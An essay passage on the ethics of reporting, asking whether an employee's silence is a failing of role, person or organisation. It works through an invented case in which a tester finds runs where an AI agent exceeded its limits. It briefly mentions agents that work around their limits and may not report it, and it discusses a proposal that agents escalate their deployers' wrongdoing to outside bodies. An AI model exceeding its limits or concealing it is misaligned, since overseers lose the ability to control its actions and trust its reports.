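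## Is silence a failing of the role, the person or the organisation?

Suppose a tester writes down, before the tests begin, which results she will send to the senior officer, then gets one of those results and doesn't send it. Her silence may be a failing of the role, the person, the organisation or a mixture of these. The officer knows only that nobody wrote to him, so he needs to learn much more before he can tell which.

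### Why a role failing may not be a personal one

Two hypothetical testers find the same fault. The first cares about users and loses sleep over it, but she can't bring herself to report it because a former boss used to humiliate anyone who brought him bad news. The second doesn't care about users, but he reports the fault within the hour because he wants a promotion and knows that the report will embarrass a rival.

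Of the two testers, only the cynical one has done what his post required. The senior officer can act on a report whatever its sender's motive, but not on a worry he never hears about. Few people, though, would call the cynic a better person than the frightened tester.

Kuennen makes a similar distinction in his essay on military AI. An officer's profession gives him objective responsibility for serving the public interest. He has subjective responsibility if he also feels responsible for what his team does with AI. Kuennen thinks officers need both, since rules can help people judge what is right but can't make them notice a problem or care enough to act. This explains why the cynical tester is worrying, as he will report the next fault only if that helps his career too.

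Blaming someone is also different from expecting her to put things right. Zheng (2018), in *What is My Role in Changing the System*, points out that people are to blame only if they exercised their own agency badly, whereas someone who isn't to blame can still fairly be expected to put things right. The frightened tester may deserve little blame, but she still has to send the report now and answer the officer's questions about the delay.

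### Five tests

Five questions help to sort out a case of silence. The table shows which answers point to each kind of failing.

| Question | Points to the role | Points to the person | Points to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was reporting part of the position? | Yes | No, but anyone who knew of the danger should have spoken | Nobody had the job, or managers gave conflicting instructions |
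| Did she know, or avoid knowing? | She would have known if she had done her job | She knew and hid it, or took care not to find out | The company kept the information from her |
| Was there a channel that worked? | Yes, and her post required her to use it | Yes, and she avoided it for reasons of her own | No |
| What would reporting have cost her? | No more than the job normally demands | Little, or only a gain she had no right to | A great deal, because the company punishes people who report |
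| Would any competent holder of the post have done the same? | No | No, and her motives explain the difference | Yes |

A contract only partly determines what a role requires. Zheng defines a social role as a set of expectations that apply to someone because of her relationships with other people, and that she and they maintain through rewards and penalties. These expectations never specify everything she must do. A tester's job description may mention only running tests, but her colleagues still expect to hear about alarming results, and she knows it. If the safety team wants to see every odd run but her manager wants only confirmed faults, that conflict is a defect the company should fix, and it partly excuses her if she stays silent.

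Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive has no excuse if he arranges not to hear bad news so that he can deny knowing about it later, or if he overlooks a common kind of mistake. He needn't have predicted that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure, but if he rewards people for finishing as fast as possible, he should expect some of them to neglect safety.

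A reporting channel works if someone with the power to act reads the messages and replies. An address on the staff website doesn't work if the last three messages to it got no answer. But an employee who has never tried the channel, and knows nobody who has, is only guessing that it doesn't work.

When asked what they would have lost by acting differently, officials often say that they had no choice. Dennis Thompson compares them with Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain does have a choice, though an unpleasant one, and investigators should ask which options someone in his position realistically had. A tester who couldn't risk talking to a newspaper may still have been able to send the senior officer a two-line message. If even that would have ended her career, most of the failing is the company's. Only what she stood to lose counts here,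 since weighing a delay to the launch is management's job, as Russell's filtering model suggests.

The standard in the final question is a competent tester, who may behave quite differently from a typical one. A competent tester understands the job, has ordinary courage and knows only what the actual tester knew. If a competent tester would also have kept quiet, the next person in the post probably will too, and replacing the present one won't help.

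There can be a role failing only if reporting was part of the position. If it was, the seriousness of the failing depends partly on what the person knew and what she risked. The question about a competent holder is the best guide to whether the company should change the post or replace the person in it.

### Why more than one party can be at fault

One person's blame doesn't reduce another's. Suppose the tester keeps the three runs to herself, and her manager would have suppressed them anyway. She might say that her silence made no difference. Thompson calls this the excuse from alternative cause. He points out that if the excuse works for one person, it works for everyone else in turn, so nobody is responsible.

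He therefore counts someone's conduct as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient cause. If the manager had not been ready to bury the runs, the tester's silence would have been necessary to keep them from the senior officer. She is responsible for keeping them from the officer, even though her manager would have done the same.

*Being implicated*, a paper on guilt and indignation, describes a harder case. Three people, unaware of each other, walk past a collapsed house and ignore the cries of a man trapped under a beam. It would have taken two of them to lift the beam, and the man dies. No single passer-by's indifference explains his death, yet it seems fitting to be indignant with all three about it.

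Suppose a company's senior officer investigated a safety concern only if two testers reported it. If two testers noticed a problem and both stayed silent, each could truthfully say that her own report would have achieved nothing. Both would still be at fault, and so would the officer.

### Verdicts on the invented case

Suppose that, in the invented case, the nine days pass and the company launches the agent without anyone having told the senior officer about the three runs. The four people who had some information would answer the questions like this:

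| Question | Tester | Capabilities researcher | Manager | Director |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the position? | Yes | No | Yes, he passes results up | He should ask for results |
| Knew? | Yes, first-hand | Only from talk at lunch | Yes, from her account | No |
| Working channel? | Probably, a message to the officer | Probably, the same | Yes | Yes, he could question management |
| Cost? | An annoyed manager | Almost nothing | Perhaps a late launch | A few minutes of a meeting |
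| Would a competent holder have done the same? | No | Yes, at first | No | Probably not |

The tester was right to tell her manager, but she should have done more, because she knew that the launch would come before the retest and had no reason to think that anyone above him had heard her concern. He told her when to retest but didn't order her to keep quiet, so she can't excuse her silence by saying that she was following orders.

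She failed in her role, but only mildly, because she did speak to somebody and may have trusted his judgment. Nothing in the case suggests a bad motive. If nobody had ever told her that testers may write to the senior officer, the company is responsible for most of this failing.

The capabilities researcher didn't fail in his role, because looking for faults wasn't his job. It would be a small personal failing, though, if he learned that the manager had put off the retest and he didn't ask whether the officer knew.

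The manager bears the most responsibility, because a large part of his job is deciding which results to pass further up. He was entitled to think that a later retest would be enough, but he should have told the officer about the runs along with his opinion. Whether he also failed as a person depends on his reasons. If he had grown used to a few bad runs from earlier agents, he made an error of judgment that many of his colleagues would have shared, which is much less serious than keeping quiet to protect a bonus.

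Santoro (2024) argues in *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* that people in a hierarchy don't all have the same power to counteract bad practices, and so bear different degrees of responsibility. This applies here, because the manager could have raised the runs with the officer as a matter of routine, while the tester had to go over his head.

Management told the director that testing was complete, but not what the tests had found. A competent director would have asked, so he also failed in his role, though less seriously than the manager did. If someone in management chose the word "complete" to stop him from asking, that person was dishonest, which is a personal failing.

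The company also failed, whatever we conclude about the four of them. It let a single manager decide whether a safety result went any further, so a result could have stalled just because that manager was on holiday or having a bad week.

### Three variants

Suppose instead that the tester writes to the senior officer on the second day, gets no reply and does nothing more. She has done most of what her role requires. The officer has failed in his own role, unless the company sends testers' messages to a mailbox nobody reads, in which case the failing is organisational. But she can't tell from his silence whether he has considered the runs or never opened the message, so with the launch a week away, a competent tester would ask once more or get a colleague on the safety team to mention the fault to him. If he replies that he has read the logs and considers the fault minor, she has normally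 done her job.

In another version she tells nobody because she assumes that a second tester, who ran similar tests, has already reported the fault. The intercom experiment suggests that people often make this kind of mistake, and it needn't come from any vice. It is still a role failing, because the company had given her the job of looking so that other people wouldn't have to guess, and her ignorance was negligent when she could have found out by asking one question. The company shares the blame if it keeps no common record of what testers have reported, since she then had no easy way to check.

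Now suppose she says nothing because she owns shares that will be worth more after a smooth launch. She has failed both in her role and as a person. She knew about the runs, had a way to report them, and left strangers exposed to a possible danger for money. A large stake strengthens the temptation but hardly makes her silence more excusable. She would have a better excuse if the company had threatened to cancel shares she had already earned, because it would then be using her savings to keep her quiet.

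But her guilt doesn't clear the company if it pays its testers in a way that rewards silence. Thompson describes a similar conflict at the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis that began in 2007. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities the banks wanted to sell, and an agency that gave poor ratings would soon lose its customers. In the year before the collapse, this work brought in nearly half the revenue of Moody's, one of the largest agencies. Some of the agencies' analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities.

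The US Senate voted to have an independent board choose the rating agency for each new issue of securities. The bank would have had to pay whether or not it liked the rating. The final law left this remedy out. A developer could do something comparable by paying testers in cash, or in shares they can't sell for several years, so that they would lose little money if a launch were late.

An outsider couldn't tell the tester who trusted a colleague from the one who was protecting her shares, because neither reported anything to the officer. For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can yet classify its delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare portal. The staff who urged managers to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user did speak up, so if anyone failed there, it was the managers or the company that set the test for referral.

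### The problem of many hands

The manager's failing in the invented case is easy to identify because only a few people were involved. In a large organisation, dozens may have contributed to a decision, which makes it harder to tell who failed. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave an early account of this difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or everybody together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and he preferred to ask what each official caused and how freely and knowingly they acted.

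In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software, and she and three co-authors later updated her argument in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes how the work of making a machine-learning model is divided. Some people collect the data and define the task. Others choose a type of model and train many versions, pick the one that scores best, or monitor it after release. Many teams also start from a model that another company trained. A fault could have come from any of these people, including those at the other company. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing harms back through borrowed models as a solvable technical problem.

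Nissenbaum also noticed that people treat software bugs as natural hazards that nobody has to answer for. Cooper and colleagues think machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because even a good statistical model gets some things wrong. A manager could say the invented agent stayed within its limits 92.5% of the time, which sounds more like a fact about the technology than something to report. People also shift blame to the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which plays a part in the death but has no intentions.

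Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors use a stricter definition in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. On their definition, the problem arises only when it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any of its members responsible.

The invented case doesn't meet this definition, since the manager at least is at fault, but a small change would produce one in which the company fails even though everyone in it acts reasonably. Suppose the company tells testers to enter bad results in a database, and the tester does so at once. The manager leaves the matter to the senior officer's assistant, who reads the database every week. The personnel office, which has no way of knowing about this task, then moves the assistant to another job, and nobody reads the entry.

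Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, call this a gap in the distribution of responsibility. They think that whether a gap is a moral problem depends on why we want to distribute responsibility. The gap matters little if we want to punish someone for the unread entry, because nobody deserves punishment, but it is serious if we want to make sure that somebody reads the next one. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* reports a related distinction between looking back to find who was responsible and looking ahead to what people must do together.

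Thompson's later work is mainly about preventing future harm. He admits that even after everyone at fault has been blamed, the harm may be far greater than all the individual faults put together. Several mild failings like the tester's could together cause a serious accident. He proposes appointing particular people to look for defects in the organisation's structure and recommend changes. If a defect then remains, everyone knows whose job it was to deal with it.

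These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, a hard combination to find because the people who know most about a company tend to work there or have friends who do. Thompson also accepts that his solution to the problem of many hands adds more hands, but he thinks it can work because the new ones have a single, precise task. In the invented company, a member of the board's safety committee could check every quarter that test results reach the senior officer. If that task was already the officer's own, he failed in his role, even though he never heard about the three runs.

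### Must employees try to change the system?

A tester has no authority to redesign her company, but on Robin Zheng's view she still has a part in changing it. Zheng writes about structural injustice, which ordinary, decent people help to maintain by going about their lives under the pressures they face. A bad reporting line is a much smaller matter, but people maintain it in a similar way, since each tester reports to her manager because every other tester does.

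According to Zheng, everyone who holds a role has an idea of how best to fill it, which she calls a role-ideal. A good teacher asks what courses her school is missing and what stops her students from learning, even if her contract doesn't mention this. Asking these questions leads her to push the boundaries of her role, which changes what other people can do in theirs. For example, a sympathetic dean has more room to act when she can point to an open letter from the teaching staff.

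A tester could add a line to her reports listing everyone above her manager who has seen the results. If other testers copied her, leaving the line blank would soon look odd, and a senior officer who wanted reports sent to him directly could cite the practice when he asked for a formal rule.

Collins, too, thinks that a job can require someone to challenge her employer's demands. Zheng goes further and wants people to push for change in all their roles, whether or not one person's effort makes a measurable difference. That sounds exhausting, but she replies that people can do it through decisions they have to make anyway, such as what to put in a report.

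Zheng also considers the objection that a whistleblower at the US National Security Agency acts from conscience and not as a good officer of the agency. She agrees that whistleblowers exercise their own moral agency, but says they do so through their role, using the powers it gives them. This seems right for testers too, since they can use their test reports to demand a better reporting line, while a stranger who made the same demand would have no such reports and would get nowhere.

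The weakness of the view is that people can push their roles in bad directions. The manager may sincerely believe that a good manager protects his team from distractions and launches on time. Zheng admits that her model doesn't determine which rival ideal is right, so we need a separate argument about what a role is for. For a tester, one such argument is that other people rely on her to look for faults.

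If Zheng is right, a tester who reports her three runs but never tries to fix the reporting line still falls a little short of her role. Zheng wouldn't want the tester's colleagues to punish her for this, but they could remind her what a good tester does or ask her to draft the new rule.

### Two objections

Someone might object that the term "role failing" is a euphemism that excuses individuals. It makes the tester's silence sound like a missed step in a procedure, even though strangers were in danger.

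Official inquiries do sometimes let people off in this way. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals and attributed much of the disaster to a "failure of imagination". According to Thompson, its analysis of management lapsed into phrases such as "Information was not shared", which leave out who should have shared it. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks the omission weakened its proposals, because readers couldn't tell which jobs needed to change.

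A properly made finding that someone failed in her role identifies who held the post and what she should have done in it. Such a failing can be very serious, as when a lifeguard doesn't watch the water. The finding leaves open whether she was also greedy or dishonest, which questions about what she knew and what she stood to lose by speaking up help to settle.

Others will worry more that the term "personal failing" lets companies escape blame. If the tester was a coward, the company can fire her, declare the problem solved and leave the reporting line unchanged. After Abu Ghraib, for example, no senior officer went to prison.

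The best protection against this is to keep investigating after finding a guilty person, and to ask whether a replacement would face the same pressures. Thompson adds that investigators need to know who did what even when they don't want to punish anyone. Richard Clarke, a counterterrorism adviser to President George W. Bush, complained that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, hadn't taken the terrorist threat seriously. He also had less direct access to the president than he'd had under Bill Clinton. Nobody could know whether to improve that access or criticise Rice without finding out what each of them had done.

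Even if we blame only the company, we still have to say what each of its members should do, because they will bear the consequences and some of them will have to carry out the reforms. Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, but Thompson doubts that much depends on the answer, because a government can fine a company either way.

### What response suits each diagnosis?

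Blame is a response to a personal failing, and people deserve more of it the more they knew and the freer they were to speak. The tester who stayed silent to protect her shares deserves a good deal of blame, and the one who froze deserves much less. A manager who had frightened the second tester would be in a poor position to blame her.

Discipline is appropriate for a role failing when the person, such as the manager, knew what the post required and could have done it. It needn't imply that he is a bad person. If he didn't know that he had to pass such results on, the company should tell him in writing, since a penalty would punish him for the company's own vagueness. Companies should also be careful about penalising late reports. A tester who comes forward on the eighth day is late, but the officer can still stop the launch. If the tester has seen someone else punished for reporting late,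 she may say nothing at all.

Removing someone from a post makes sense when other people can no longer rely on them in it. The tester who hid results for money should lose her post, because nobody could trust her next report. A conscientious person who can't bring herself to give powerful people bad news might be happier in a different job, and the company could move her without disgrace. It should first make sure that its managers aren't the reason she is afraid.

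If any competent person in the post would have kept quiet, the company should redesign the post. Thompson draws a lesson from Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 and killed 11 workers. The agency that regulated offshore drilling also had to promote it, and the government later split the agency into three. If the manager in the invented case is responsible for both the launch date and the test results, he has the same conflict on a small scale. The company could warn him and also have the results sent to the officer automatically, so that he can't hold them back.

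### When AI agents do the research

Companies that use AI agents to do research have to decide in advance who is supposed to notice when something goes wrong. If the agents run thousands of experiments overnight, the researcher often won't know about a problem, so whether she knew matters less than whether somebody had the job of finding out. The obvious candidates are the person who sets the agents' tasks and accepts their results, and a named safety researcher who checks samples of the logs. Both should have to report what they find. In *Whistleblowing and the machine*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose that in some contexts the agents also have a role-based duty to escalate evidence of severe wrongdoing by the people who make or deploy them. An agent would go first to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor and finally to a regulator. It could skip the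 compliance staff in an emergency, and go further if they didn't act in time, but it couldn't email anyone it liked. An institution would screen its claims before treating them as protected whistleblowing. Slavkovik and colleagues concede that this is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing, because current machines aren't built to recognise that their own operation might be illegal or unethical. For now, it is probably better to treat the "duty" as a requirement on the designers, since an agent that stays silent is no more to blame than Nissenbaum's bullet. The proposal also covers only severe wrongdoing, which three unexplained runs are not. An agent that works around its limits may not reliably report that fault, so people shouldn't take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Any reports it does make will help only if someone has the job of reading them.
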